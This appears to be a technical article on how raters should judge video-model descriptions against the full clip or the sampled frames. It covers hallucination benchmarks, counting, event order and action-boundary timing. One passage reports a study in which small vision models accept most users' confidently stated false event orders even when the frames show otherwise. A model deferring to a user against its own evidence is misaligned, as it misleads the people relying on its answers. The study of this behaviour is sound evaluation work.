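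The surrounding frames also help. In another test, at 8 frames per second, Liu and colleagues deleted every frame that belonged to an event needed for the answer. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on the 300 questions fell by about half, from 30.7 to 15.7 per cent. Without the event, the model still correctly answered 23.9 per cent of the questions that asked for a description of an action, perhaps because the positions before and after a movement narrow down what happened in between. On questions about whether something happened at all, its accuracy was 5.0 per cent. An accuracy of 15.7 per cent on the Miss questions would give about 18 correct answers, including those the model would get right from the text alone.

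That leaves about ten of the 28 unexplained, although the estimate comes from a different model and a wider set of questions. The Miss questions may be easier to guess than most because more of them are probably about a single event. When a question depends on several events, the frames often show at least one, which makes it Partial. This could also explain why accuracy was no lower on Miss questions than on Partial ones. Grading errors account for only one or two of the 28, since the automatic judge that marked the open-ended answers accepted between 1.1 and 2.1 per cent of those that human annotators rejected. The reviewers may have overlooked some evidence, but hindsight would have made them more likely to see it.

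The choice of standard also affects how much extra frames appear to help. At 8 frames per second, Qwen3.5-27B had sufficient evidence for 291 of the 300 questions and answered 82 correctly, 81 of them with sufficient evidence. The higher rate added four correct answers by the clip standard (78 to 82) and 57 by a strict frame standard (24 to 81).

The second figure makes the model look better than it is. The model's accuracy on Full questions at the higher rate was 27.8 per cent, only slightly above its 23.9 per cent on questions for which the frames showed none of the evidence. Many of the 81 supported answers may therefore also have been guesses. The frame standard counts an answer as supported if the evidence was available, even if the model did not use it, so the standard removes only some of the lucky guesses.

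Testing whether an answer depended on the evidence requires changing the evidence. Yang and colleagues took questions that can be answered only from the order of events and shuffled or reversed the frames. A model that had relied on the order should then change its answer. On questions about what the video shows, Gemini 3 Flash changed 54 per cent of its previously correct answers, the highest share among the fourteen models, and Qwen3-VL-32B changed 27 per cent. In *VIDHAL*, Choong, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) had models rank captions by accuracy and replaced each video with its single most informative frame. The models often produced the same ranking as they had with the full set of frames. Both results suggest that models often answer without using the temporal evidence, even when they have it.

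### What published benchmarks do

Benchmark papers seldom state which standard they use. In image captioning they don't need to, because the annotators and the model usually see the same image. In *HalDec-Bench* (2026), for example, annotators judged captions against the same still image the captioning model had. With text, researchers often judge answers by the facts, regardless of what information the model had. The annotators for *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared 900 answers to quiz-like questions with a reference answer and consulted outside sources if that did not settle the matter. Video combines the two situations, because the model works from images but the rater often knows facts that the images do not show.

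Definitions of hallucination in video benchmarks leave open whether the standard is the full clip or the sampled frames. *VIDHALLUC* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) defines hallucination as inaccurate or fabricated responses that fail "to accurately reflect the input data". Choong and colleagues write of details that "contradict the provided visual content". Yang and colleagues distinguish answers that contradict the video from answers that contradict world knowledge, but do not distinguish the video from the sampled frames. In practice, all three groups took their correct answers from the complete video or from text written about it.

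| Benchmark | Where the correct answers came from | What the models received |
|---|---|---|
| *VIDHALLUC* | Existing captions, processed by GPT-4; nine people checked every question against the videos | 8 to 100 frames, or 1 frame per second |
| *VIDHAL* | Captions that GPT-4o wrote from the notes in existing datasets; people checked 100 of the 1,000 examples | 8 to 32 frames, or 1 frame per second |
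| *INFACT* | Existing datasets, instructional videos and synthetic videos, with human checks | 16 frames |
| *Moment-Video* | People who wrote and cross-checked questions from the videos | Up to 64 frames at 1 frame per second, or the provider's own processing |

The human checks in *VIDHALLUC* were thorough, and the nine checkers corrected 1,045 of the 9,295 questions, about one in nine. Choosing the full clip or the sampled frames as the standard probably makes little difference for most of the benchmark, because nearly nine in ten questions are about the main action in a video. Those videos average 22 seconds, so eight frames would be just under three seconds apart, and the main action usually lasts longer than that.

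Frame sampling is more likely to affect the 600 questions about the order of events, because their videos average 41 seconds and eight frames would be about five seconds apart. Li and colleagues observe that models did poorly on actions in quick succession, such as lifting a cup and then putting it down, and that nearly half of the wrong answers included only one action. They attribute this to visual encoders that represent similar-looking actions in similar ways. They may be right, but frames that missed one of the two actions would produce the same error. The scores, from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now of historical interest, but later papers still cite the benchmark, and anyone who reruns it with a newer model has to choose a sampling rate again.

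*VIDHAL* is further removed from the frames because GPT-4o wrote its captions from the captions, questions and answers that came with the source datasets. Each video has one accurate caption and two increasingly inaccurate ones. About 15 people then checked each of 100 examples, and on average 87 per cent of their judgements matched the intended order. Their agreement shows that the captions differ in accuracy as intended, but not that a viewer with eight frames could tell them apart.

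Yang and colleagues came closest to asking whether the evidence was sufficient. To check that their distorted videos were still usable, they had three annotators decide whether each question was still answerable before choosing an answer. The annotators checked 200 examples for each kind of distortion and found at least 98.5 per cent answerable, and their answers almost always matched the original ones. The frame standard requires the same question. If the annotators had seen the 16 frames instead of the distorted video, the check would have tested whether the models had enough information to answer.

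*Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversation videos, most explicitly acknowledges a mismatch between what raters and models see. Trained raters marked when a speaker showed signs such as hesitation, interest or scepticism. They watched videos of about 30 seconds to three minutes, while the models received excerpts of 5 to 20 seconds. Ravi and colleagues say that the raters had "more context than the model receives" and that some labels may not be recoverable from the excerpt. The missing evidence here lies before and after the excerpt rather than between frames, but in both cases a model can give the most sensible reading of its input and still be marked wrong.

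Ravi and colleagues also tested five trained raters under the models' conditions, showing them only the excerpts. The raters scored 38.9 on average and the best general-purpose model scored 40.9, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for closely related signs and more weight to labels with stronger support from raters. Given the human result, the model's low score doesn't prove that it is bad at reading people. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the raters judged 313 excerpts and the models 2,372. The correct labels also pool several people's judgements, so an individual could fall short even after watching the whole video. Those judgements are subjective, and agreement on interest, for example, was only 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scoring individual raters who had watched the whole video would show how much of the shortfall comes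 from missing context.

### Marking truth and support separately

A project can use both standards by marking each claim twice, once for whether it is true in the clip and once for whether the sampled frames support it. Developers can tell more about what to fix from both marks than from either alone. If a claim is true but unsupported, the model guessed correctly, and the developer could add frames or have the model express some doubt. If a claim is false but was the natural reading of the frames, the most direct remedy is better sampling. If a claim is false and nothing in the frames suggested it, the fault is probably in the model, and extra frames may not help.

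Adding "unknown" as a third label, as in *HalDec-Bench*, takes less work than adding a second mark but does not replace it. Raters use "unknown" when they can't determine whether a claim is true, but they have seen more than the model. A rater who has watched the cat push the cup has no reason to choose that label, even if the sampled frames don't show the push.

The second mark, for whether the frames support a claim, takes a lot of work because it has to be judged again for every set of frames, whereas the claim's truth in the clip stays the same however a developer samples it. The *Moment-Video* audit covered five models at two sampling rates. Some models had matching counts of Full, Partial and Miss questions, which suggests that they shared the same frames and leaves about five different sets. Marking support for 300 questions would therefore take roughly 1,500 judgements, not counting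 the second reviewer's.

People who wrote examples for Chen and colleagues' benchmark of hallucination detectors, using videos of about 50 seconds, completed 24.5 an hour at 0.63 Australian dollars each. At that pace, 300 judgements would take about 12 hours and 1,500 about 61. These figures are only a rough guide, because writing an example is a different job from judging evidence, and looking through six frames is much quicker than looking through 128. Long descriptions take more time. If a description contains 25 claims, a second mark that takes ten seconds per claim adds more than four minutes.

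Most of that work is avoidable. Claims about things that stay in view, such as the colour of the cup, rarely need a separate mark for support. A team can use the frame log to find claims about brief events, for which the two standards are most likely to give different results. If the team only wants to know how often its model guesses, it can mark a random sample, as Liu and colleagues did with 300 of their 1,000 questions.

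The order of the two judgements also affects the cost. Someone who has watched the cat push the cup will find it hard to judge what the six frames alone would have shown. One rater can do both jobs by recording a judgement of the frames before playing the clip. This saves the cost of a second rater, but the rater may be reluctant to abandon a first impression. Using separate raters avoids that problem.

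If the provider does not disclose the sampled frames, nobody can judge what they support, so the full clip is the only usable standard.

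## Judging whether, how often and in what order events happened

The same frames can be enough to decide one claim about an event but not another, so a rater has to identify the kind of claim before judging whether the frames support it. The table gives a strict rule for each kind and applies it to the example's six frames, taken every 2 seconds from 0 to 10 s.

| Claim | What the frames must show | In the example |
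|---|---|---|
| It happened | The event itself in one clear frame, or a change that only the event could produce | "The cup fell" passes; "the cat touched the cup" fails |
| It never happened | No sign of the event, and no gap that could hide it | "The cat never touched the cup" fails |
| It happened *n* times | Every occurrence, a break between each one and the next, and no room for another | "The cat pushed the cup once" fails |
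| It moved this way | Usually two frames of the same movement, close enough together to allow only one reading | "The cup went from the table to the floor" passes; "the paw moved to the left" fails |
| A came before B | A frame of A and a later frame of B, or a frame with A finished and B still to come | "The cat stood by the cup before it broke" passes; "the cup fell before it broke" fails |

Raters who judge from the complete video can use the same rules. Neighbouring frames of an ordinary video are only a few hundredths of a second apart, so far fewer events could go unseen between them than between sampled frames.

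### Events that no frame shows

Two frames can prove that an event happened even if neither shows it. In *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled sets of four or six stills from videos of people handling objects. They accepted that an action had happened if a frame showed it, or if two frames showed a change that only this action could produce. For example, if a lamp is off in one frame and lit in the next, someone switched it on in between. A lamp that is already lit in the first frame does not prove that someone switched it on during the video, because it may have been on before the video started.

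"The cup fell" can be accepted on this basis because the cup is on the table at 6 s and on the floor at 8 s. "The cat pushed it" cannot, because Feng and colleagues distinguish descriptions of a result from descriptions of an operation or a contact. A change of state can establish a result, but an operation or a contact has to be visible. Someone who objects that the cup might have been thrown is reading "fell" as a description of how the cup got to the floor, and "the cup ended up on the floor" would avoid that objection.

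Whether this kind of inference works depends largely on the verb. Feng and colleagues built sets of frames that mostly showed the start and end of an episode, without the middle. These frames failed to establish 87 per cent of handling actions, such as lifting or touching, but 14 to 25 per cent of actions in the other classes, such as moving, opening or switching on. Handling rarely leaves a lasting change, so raters can expect claims about touching to fail more often than claims about moving or breaking.

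People seem able to apply these criteria consistently. Two annotators independently labelled 128 sets of frames and agreed on every label for 125 of them. The sets showed distinct household objects, and Feng and colleagues chose the frames for the purpose, so agreement would probably be lower on ordinary sampled frames.

Proving that an event happened from what came before and after it is different from guessing the most plausible event in between. *Black Swan* (2024) tests such guesses by showing a model the beginning and end of a video of an unpredictable event and asking what happened in the middle. LLaVA-Video answered 58.6 per cent of 150 multiple-choice questions correctly. It reached 68.6 per cent when given people's written notes on what the visible parts showed and how events had developed. The model is old, but any viewer would be uncertain, because several events can lead to the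 same ending.

### Claims that something never happened

The six frames support the statement "No frame shows the cat touching the cup", but not the broader claim "The cat never touched the cup", which is false. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) state the rule for text that failing to find something in a record justifies a "no" only if the record is complete for everything the question covers. For example, a full index of a conference's main track can't show that no paper in any track had a certain title. The language models they tested often treated partial records as complete.

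In the cat and cup example, the question covers all 12 seconds, but the frames show only six instants. None comes after 10 s, so they don't support even the claim that "the cat stayed to the end".

Sparse frames can still rule out some events. If a cup is whole at 10 s, it did not break before then, because a broken cup stays broken. Sparse frames can also rule out an event that always lasts longer than the sampling interval and would be recognisable in any frame taken during it. They cannot rule out a brief event that leaves no trace, such as a touch, a glance or a spoken word.

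*When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) gives an example of a model ignoring this limit. A Qwen model received 64 evenly spaced frames and had to choose between an accurate statement about a wooden cabinet coming back into view and a denial that this happened. It chose the denial, reasoning that the cabinet was visible in all 64 frames, although the cabinet could have briefly left view between two of them. When both statements assumed the cabinet's return, the model used the same frames and placed the return in the first one, which the evidence did not justify either.

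A rater who works from the frames should mark such a denial as not established rather than false. Denials are hard to notice because descriptions seldom use the word "never". "The cat sat still throughout", "only the dog moved" and "she left without looking back" all make negative claims about every moment of a clip.

### Counting

An exact count is partly a negative claim. "The player hit the ball twice" means there were at least two hits and no third. Frames can often show that there were at least two, but only if they capture a break between the hits. For example, two frames of a paw on a cup could come from two pushes or one long one.

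Li, Ding and Li (2026) point out in *Counting Beyond Frames* that when a movement repeats quickly, whole cycles can pass between neighbouring frames, and the frames don't show how many. In the worst case the movement disappears. If a hand waves exactly once a second and the frames are a second apart, every frame shows the hand in the same place.

A developer who knows roughly how long the events last can work out a sufficient frame rate. If the sampling interval is no longer than the shortest occurrence or the shortest gap between occurrences, every occurrence and every gap will contain at least one frame. Half-second claps with quarter-second gaps need four frames per second. At lower rates, the frames can only support "at least *n* times", where *n* is the number of separate occurrences they show, unless the event can happen only once, such as a particular cup breaking.

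Models miscount even when the frames are sufficient. In *The Low-Frequency Trap*, Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026) generated 2,190 videos, each 24 seconds long, with known event times. In the Bounce Ball task a ball hits walls, in Blinking an object flashes, and in State Machine a display changes state and stays in it until the next change. The videos contained between 0 and 12 events, at rates from one every two seconds to four per second. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which received about one frame per second, gave the exact count for 19.6 per cent of the Bounce Ball videos, 6.4 per cent of Blinking and 37.1 per cent of State Machine.

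Sampling explains part of this pattern. At one switch per second, each state lasts a second, so sampling one frame per second captures every state. At this switching rate, Gemini was reliable for up to 12 switches, answering correctly on at least 80% of videos. At 1.5 switches per second, the frames miss some states, and Gemini was reliable only up to two switches. A flash leaves no lasting change for a later frame to show, and Gemini didn't count flashes reliably at any flash rate.

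Baskar and colleagues then sampled frames more densely. In a separate test, they supplied three frames for each event: one at the event, one a tenth of a second before it and one a tenth of a second after. GPT-5.6 Sol could take no more than 50 images, so they could not test it at 4 frames per second, but they did run the event-centred test on it.

| Frames supplied | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Bounce Ball | Gemini 3.6 Flash, State Machine | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blinking | GPT-5.6 Sol, State Machine |
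|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 19.6% | 37.1% | 7.1% | – |
| 2 per second | – | – | 14.4% | 55.5–58.8% |
| 4 per second | 29.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| Three around each event | 68.6% | 6.3% | 76.4% | 8.5% |

Sampling four frames per second was enough to capture every state even at the fastest rate, but Gemini's accuracy on State Machine rose by less than four points. Missing frames therefore explain only a small part of its errors on that task.

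The event-centred frames helped most on Bounce Ball. Gemini's counts were nearly perfect for up to five bounces, but it was right only 57 per cent of the time at eight and almost never at ten or more. Even these results may overstate the model's ability to count events, because with three images per event it could get the answer by dividing the number of images by three.

Event-centred frames made both models much worse on State Machine. Baskar and colleagues suggest that a model needs the frames between events to detect that a state has persisted. That fits the rule about breaks, but it can't be the whole explanation, because event-centred frames raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 26.6 to 69.4 per cent on this task.

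Baskar and colleagues also asked the models to list the time of each event. When Gemini received four frames per second on Bounce Ball, its counts improved, but its lists' agreement with the true times fell from 36.6 to 3.7 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and invented events. In 28.3 per cent of the trials, the count was right but the list was poor. They conclude that extra frames can raise the counting score without the model recovering the events more faithfully. Gemini may instead have detected the bounces but made mistakes when converting frame positions into seconds. Either way, a rater can't treat a model's list of times as proof of its count.

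*RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) used clips with 1 to 20 repetitions to separate the effect of frame sampling from that of the count. Sampling more frames helped; for clips with 20 repetitions, going from one to eight frames per repetition cut Cosmos-Reason2-8B's average error from 14.0 to 4.6. But at a constant eight frames per repetition, Qwen3-VL-8B's average error still rose from 2.9 for 5 repetitions to 7.9 for 20. A simple classifier could recover the count from the strongest models' internal states more accurately than the models' answers gave it, and those answers clustered around a few numbers. Because errors can be larger at high counts even with dense sampling, a rater with limited time should check those counts first.

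### Direction of movement

Two frames are usually enough to show which way something is moving, but they may not be if it is a repeating pattern, like the escalator in Zhang's example. Suppose the steps are 40 cm apart and move at 50 cm per second. After 0.8 seconds each step has reached the position of the one ahead, and the picture looks unchanged. After 0.7 seconds the steps seem to have moved slightly backwards. The true movement is the shortest one that fits both frames, and so the most natural reading, only if the frames are less than 0.4 seconds apart.

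Models also get directions wrong when the frames are clear. According to *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026), most video models performed near chance on simple videos of one object moving left, right, up or down. Special training raised accuracy on a test of this kind from 25.9 to 85.9 per cent.

People tend to see the direction they expect. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) draws on an experiment in which ten people watched 360 three-second clips, each once forwards and once backwards, and judged which way the clip was playing. They misjudged 9 per cent of the forward clips and 39 per cent of the reversed ones. Overall, they were right 61.1 per cent of the time for back-and-forth movements, compared with 81 to 85 per cent for other kinds of movement. These viewers saw every frame, so someone judging from a few stills has less to go on and should require frames that show the change instead of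 relying on what usually happens.

### Order

A frame from each of two events is enough to order them, but it isn't always necessary. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, someone turns on a lamp and opens a notebook. If one frame shows the lamp off, a later one shows it lit with the notebook still closed, and a final one shows the notebook open, they would prove that the lamp came first, even if none of them shows a hand on either object.

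If two changes happen between the same two frames, the frames do not establish their order. Feng and colleagues apply this rule even when the final arrangement favours one order, as when a pair of shoes rests on a folded garment. By their rule, the six frames do not establish that the cup fell before it broke, since both changes happened between 6 and 8 s and the cup could have cracked on the table. A lenient rater would accept that the cup fell first because that order is overwhelmingly likely.

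Claims that something happened "first" also imply that something else had not already happened. If one frame shows A and a later frame shows B, B could still have happened before A without appearing in any frame. To deal with this, Feng and colleagues specify which occurrence they mean when an action could repeat, and assume that nothing repeats or reverses unseen between frames. Raters of free descriptions need a similar assumption, or they will have to reject almost every claim about order.

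Feng and colleagues used these labels to test whether models can detect when frames do not establish the order of two actions. For each of 579 pairs of actions, they prepared several sets of frames, usually including some that established the order and some that did not. They compared sets with the same number of frames. The models could answer "unclear".

| Model | Correct when the frames settled the order | Answered "unclear" when they did not |
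|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning on | 95.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9% | 21.6% |

The best models did well, but their prompt included an instruction to answer "unclear" unless the images established the order. An ordinary request to describe a video doesn't include that instruction, so these figures probably overstate how often a model would decline to state an order when describing one.

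The weaker models' unsupported answers were better than chance, because the frames contained hints of the right answer, though not proof. When thirteen open configurations chose the same action regardless of the order in which the question listed the two, they were right in 58 to 84 per cent of cases.

*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found that sampling frames more densely raised models' accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but the models were less likely to detect when the correct option was missing.

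### When the user has already stated an order

A model sometimes takes the order of events from the user. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Caved or Convinced*, studied what happens when a user confidently states which of two events came first. They wanted to separate two reasons a model might accept a false claim: the frames may not have shown the events, or the model may have seen them and deferred to the user anyway.

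They built 500 test videos for each frame budget by inserting two short clips of unrelated actions into background footage. Each video had a twin with the two actions swapped, so the same claim was true of one and false of the other. They could also shift all the sampled frames in time without changing the number of frames. With 16 frames spaced 5 to 11 seconds apart and actions lasting 1.8 to 4.5 seconds, one shift put a frame in each action and another missed both.

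Their measure, J, is the share of true claims that a model accepts minus the share of false claims it accepts. A model that accepts every true claim and no false ones scores 1, and one that accepts both equally often scores 0. When the sampled frames miss both actions, they are identical for the two twins, so the design forces J to be 0. The informative results therefore come from the grid that caught both actions.

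| Open model, both actions sampled | Accuracy with no claim | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 76% | 98% | 93% | 0.05 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 78% | 99% | 95% | 0.05 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76% | 77% | 26% | 0.51 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 73% | 95% | 82% | 0.12 |
| Molmo2-8B | 83% | 99% | 87% | 0.12 |
| Four others | 50–52% | 84–97% | 84–97% | 0–0.02 |

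Five of the nine models could identify the order of events when nobody suggested an answer. Four of those five still accepted 82 to 95 per cent of users' false claims. Only InternVL3 relied much on the frames when they contradicted the user.

Cao and colleagues checked that the two action frames were responsible for the five models' success. Replacing those frames with background reduced the models to chance, while replacing the same number of background frames made little difference. Adding timestamps did not help when the frames had missed the actions. Using more frames does not always help either. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell to about 53 per cent with 24 frames, even though these still included both actions, apparently because the actions made up a smaller share of the input.

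These are small models, and the study does not show how far the largest current ones defer to users. Raters can account for this by reading the prompt as well as the output. If the user wrote "after the dog barked, the cat jumped", a description that repeats this order may be based only on the prompt.

### The reversal test

Cao and colleagues also propose a test of whether a model's answer about order comes from the frames, in which the model is never shown the user's claim.

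1. Sample frames from the video and ask the model which event came first. Record the probability it gives to "A first".
2. Reverse the same frames, ask again and record the new probability.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first. Repeat with slightly shifted sampling grids and average the differences.
4. If the average is at least 0.3 in either direction, give an answer: A first if it is positive, B first if it is negative.
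5. Otherwise, try again with more frames. If the difference is still small at the largest budget, abstain.

A model that relies only on a bias toward A coming first might give that order a probability of 0.9 both times, for a difference of zero, while one that detects the actual order might give 0.9 and then 0.1, for a difference of 0.8.

The table compares the test with always answering from 32 evenly spaced frames, for the five models that could read the order. Coverage is the share of videos for which the test produced an answer. The last column is coverage multiplied by the error rate.

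| Model | Accuracy, always answering | Coverage of the test | Accuracy when it answered | Wrong answers per 100 videos, always answering and with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 51% | 47% | 92% | 49, 4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 75% | 74% | 97% | 25, 2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 71% | 70% | 97% | 29, 2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65% | 63% | 100% | 35, 0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 78% | 85% | 95% | 22, 4 |

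The accuracy of 92 to 100 per cent applies only to videos for which the test gave an answer. For most models, the test gave about as many correct answers as always answering did, and it replaced nearly all the wrong ones with abstentions. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 raised coverage for the five models combined from 67 to 90 per cent but lowered accuracy from 96 to 88 per cent.

The test can abstain because a model cannot read order, even when the frames show it. For the four models with this problem, it abstained on 87 to 94 per cent of videos, whatever the frames contained. When the test does give an order, the frames behind the original description may not have shown it, because the test draws new frames. To check that description, a developer would have to run the comparison on the logged frames alone, which Cao and colleagues did not test.

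Their main videos also avoid the common case where the frames catch one event and miss the other. In a separate experiment, LLaVA-OneVision tended to be right when only the earlier action was visible and wrong when only the later one was. These results are consistent with the model simply naming whichever action is visible as the first, a tendency Feng and colleagues found in most of the open configurations they tested. Cao and colleagues instead attribute the results to the visible action's position in the sequence, but a model that used position sensibly would be right in both cases. If the model is just naming the visible action, reversing the frames would leave its answer unchanged and the test would correctly abstain.

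The test works less well on events with a natural order. The inserted actions were unrelated, so neither order looked odd, but reversed frames of the cup would show fragments on the floor and then a whole cup on the table. Models may not report such a sequence in the order shown. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) describes models that were shown a reversed time-lapse of a construction site, so that the building came down, and answered that it was "being constructed". If a model assumes the usual order, it will give the same answer for the original and reversed frames, and the test will result in an abstention even though the frames show the order.

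## Judging when an action starts, ends and counts as done

Two people who agree that a woman opened a door can still disagree about when she began, or how far the door had to move to count as opened. Watching frame by frame may not help, because they disagree about which frames the words describe. Raters need one rule for claims that depend on a disputed boundary, and another for actions that may have ended before achieving their result.

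### Measuring the overlap between two timings

Researchers usually compare two timings of an action by their temporal IoU (intersection over union), which is the time the two intervals share divided by the time covered by at least one of them. Identical intervals score 1, and intervals that do not overlap score 0.

The score depends heavily on the length of the action. Suppose one rater times an action from 10 to 12 seconds and another from 9.5 to 12.5 seconds. The two intervals share 2 seconds and together cover 3, so the IoU is 0.67. The same half-second differences on a 20-second action give 20/21, or 0.95. For short actions, the direction of the differences matters too. If the second rater starts and ends half a second later than the first, the IoU of the 2-second action drops to 0.6, while that of the 20-second action stays at 0.95. For the cat's 0.3-second push, a difference of a tenth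 of a second at each end is enough to lower the IoU to 0.6.

Many projects count two timings as matching if their intersection over union (IoU) is at least 0.5. A rater who marks the end exactly right can mark the start of a 20-second action up to ten seconds late and still match, but the start of a 2-second action at most one second late. IoU is therefore a poor check on a claim such as "she began at 5 s", which concerns a single boundary. For such claims, a project should also record errors in seconds.

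### How closely people agree

Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and Gupta (2017), in *What Actions are Needed for Understanding Human Actions in Videos?*, asked crowd workers to mark the start and end of actions that already had timings. The average intersection over union (IoU) between the new and old timings was 72.5 per cent in Charades, a set of videos of everyday activities at home, and 58.7 per cent in MultiTHUMOS, a set of sports videos. In Charades, the median error was 0.9 seconds at the start of an action and 1.4 seconds at the end.

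Sigurdsson and colleagues found that intersection over union (IoU) rose with action length (a correlation of 0.50) and concluded that people find longer actions easier to time. Some of that rise is built into the measure, because an error of one second lowers IoU less for a long action than for a short one. The error in seconds at the start also shrank as actions got longer, but this correlation was only 0.18.

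Unclear start and end points explain part of the disagreement between annotators, but not all of it. The second annotator's interval covered only 82.7 per cent of the middle third of an action, where one would expect nearly complete agreement. Some annotators probably marked a different occurrence of the action or understood the label differently.

Long actions can also produce large disagreements. In *Diagnosing Error in Temporal Action Detectors*, Alwassel, Caba Heilbron and colleagues (2018) collected three new timings for each action in ActivityNet from 168 crowd workers. The median IoU over all pairs of the four timings, including the original, was 64.1 per cent for the whole dataset. If one timing of a 30-second action sat centrally inside another, that score would mean they differed by more than five seconds at each end.

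When annotators work from sentences instead of action names, they may also disagree about which moment the sentence describes. *Video Activity Localisation with Uncertainties in Temporal Boundary* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 42 per cent of the boundaries that five annotators marked for one set of sentences agreed at an IoU of 0.5 or more, and 35 per cent for another set, ActivityNet Captions. The original study, *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval* (2020), suggests a likely reason for the disagreement over ActivityNet Captions. The dataset's first annotators had written a paragraph about each video and then timed its sentences, while the new annotators saw each sentence on its own. Some of the new intervals did not overlap the original at all.

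*When Did It Happen?* (Ignat, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports much better agreement. Two of the researchers timed actions in lifestyle videos and scored between 0.78 and 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They had designed the task themselves, which probably helped. Alpha also penalizes disagreements about short actions less than IoU does, because it compares them with the spread of times across the whole video, so a difference of one second counts for little when the action times are spread over a minute.

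### When datasets use different conventions

Some differences come from unwritten conventions. In *Trespassing the Boundaries*, Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues (2017) compared an example of "pour" from each of three first-person video datasets. In BEOID, the labelled interval fits tightly around the pouring. In GTEA Gaze+, it starts late, when some oil is already in the pan. In CMU, it includes picking up the container and putting it down. A claim that someone poured oil for six seconds could be right under one convention and wrong under another.

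The timings also varied within each dataset. One "cut pepper" in GTEA Gaze+ lasts 3 seconds and covers a single slice, while another lasts 80 seconds, from picking up the knife to slicing the whole pepper.

For a time, researchers had reason to think that annotators' disagreements about action boundaries hardly affected comparisons between models. When Sigurdsson and colleagues excluded the zones around the boundaries from their test, scores rose by about one percentage point and the ranking of the models did not change. Alwassel and colleagues also concluded that disagreement between annotators was not a significant barrier to improving detectors.

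A recent result shows that the convention for marking where moments start and end can determine how systems rank. In *Towards Agentic Video Corpus Moment Retrieval*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built RELAY, which searches a collection for the video and the moment that match a written query, without training it on the benchmarks' labels. RELAY's intervals tended to be shorter than the official ones, as did those of people asked to mark the moments again. The researchers then used 20 labelled examples to choose a margin of two seconds, which they added to each side of RELAY's intervals. The table shows how often each system picked the right video and an interval with an IoU of at least 0.5.

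| Benchmark | VideoSearch-R1, trained on such labels | RELAY | RELAY with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charades-FIG | 13.4% | 11.8% | 21.4% |
| DiDeMo-FIG | 30.2% | 14.9% | 32.4% |
| ActivityNet-FIG | 22.3% | 22.4% | 24.9% |

Adding the margin moved RELAY from behind to ahead on two benchmarks, although it gave the system no new information about any video. The gain was smallest on ActivityNet-FIG, where the moments last 40 seconds on average, compared with 8 seconds on Charades-FIG. This is expected, because a margin of a given length changes IoU less when the moment is longer. A model trained on a benchmark's labels can learn its convention for marking starts and ends, and may then score higher than a model whose timings are closer to what a new group of people would mark.

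### Agreeing on the phases of an action

Moltisanti and colleagues proposed a shared convention called Rubicon Boundaries, named after a psychological model of how people pass from intention to action. It divides an action into two phases. The action starts with the pre-actional phase, which is the last preliminary movement that the goal requires, such as reaching for the handle of a fridge. It ends with the actional phase, which is the movement that achieves the goal, such as pulling the fridge open. Cutting a pepper therefore starts when the knife moves towards the pepper, not when someone fetches the knife.

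The convention made trained or careful annotators more consistent. On a set of actions from BEOID, people who received only each action's name had an average IoU of 0.63 with one another. A different group, who used the phases, averaged 0.83, and their scores varied about half as much. For 12 of 13 actions, people agreed better on the two phases together than on either phase alone, although this is partly because the combined interval is longer.

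Crowd workers benefited much less. Moltisanti and colleagues tested them on two actions, and their agreement improved only marginally. Only a quarter of the workers correctly answered the questions that checked whether they understood the phases, although university students had applied the same definitions without help. The workers may have read the instructions too quickly, or the definitions may be hard to grasp from text alone. A project that adopts the phases should therefore train its raters and test them before using their timings.

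By this convention, the cat's push would start when the paw moves towards the cup, not at contact as in the original example. Either choice can work if every rater makes the same one. But the phases do not determine how finely to divide an action. Moltisanti and colleagues leave open whether cutting up a whole tomato is one long action or several short ones, and the answer affects any claim about how many times something happened.

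### Combining several people's timings

Even with a shared convention, several people will produce several timings, and most datasets need one. In *The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset* (2020), Damen, Doughty and colleagues describe how they combined the timings of four crowd workers for each action in a large set of kitchen videos:

1. For each timing, compute its average IoU with the others.
2. Choose the timing with the highest average.
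3. Find the timing that overlaps most with the chosen one.
4. If the IoU of these two is above 0.5, use all the time that either of them covers. Otherwise, use the chosen timing alone.

Suppose the four workers mark 3.0–5.0 s, 3.4–5.2 s, 1.0–5.0 s and 3.2–4.4 s. The first timing has the highest average IoU with the others, 0.61, and its best match is the second, with an IoU of 0.73. Combining these two gives an interval of 3.0–5.2 s. Averaging all four starts and ends would give 2.65–4.9 s, because the worker who marked 1.0 s makes the average start earlier.

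Damen and colleagues also tried the average, the median, the shortest and the longest timing, and found that unusual timings distorted all four. Using only the timing with the highest agreement worked well but sometimes cut the action too short. Combining it with its best match raised the average length from 3.5 to 3.7 seconds.

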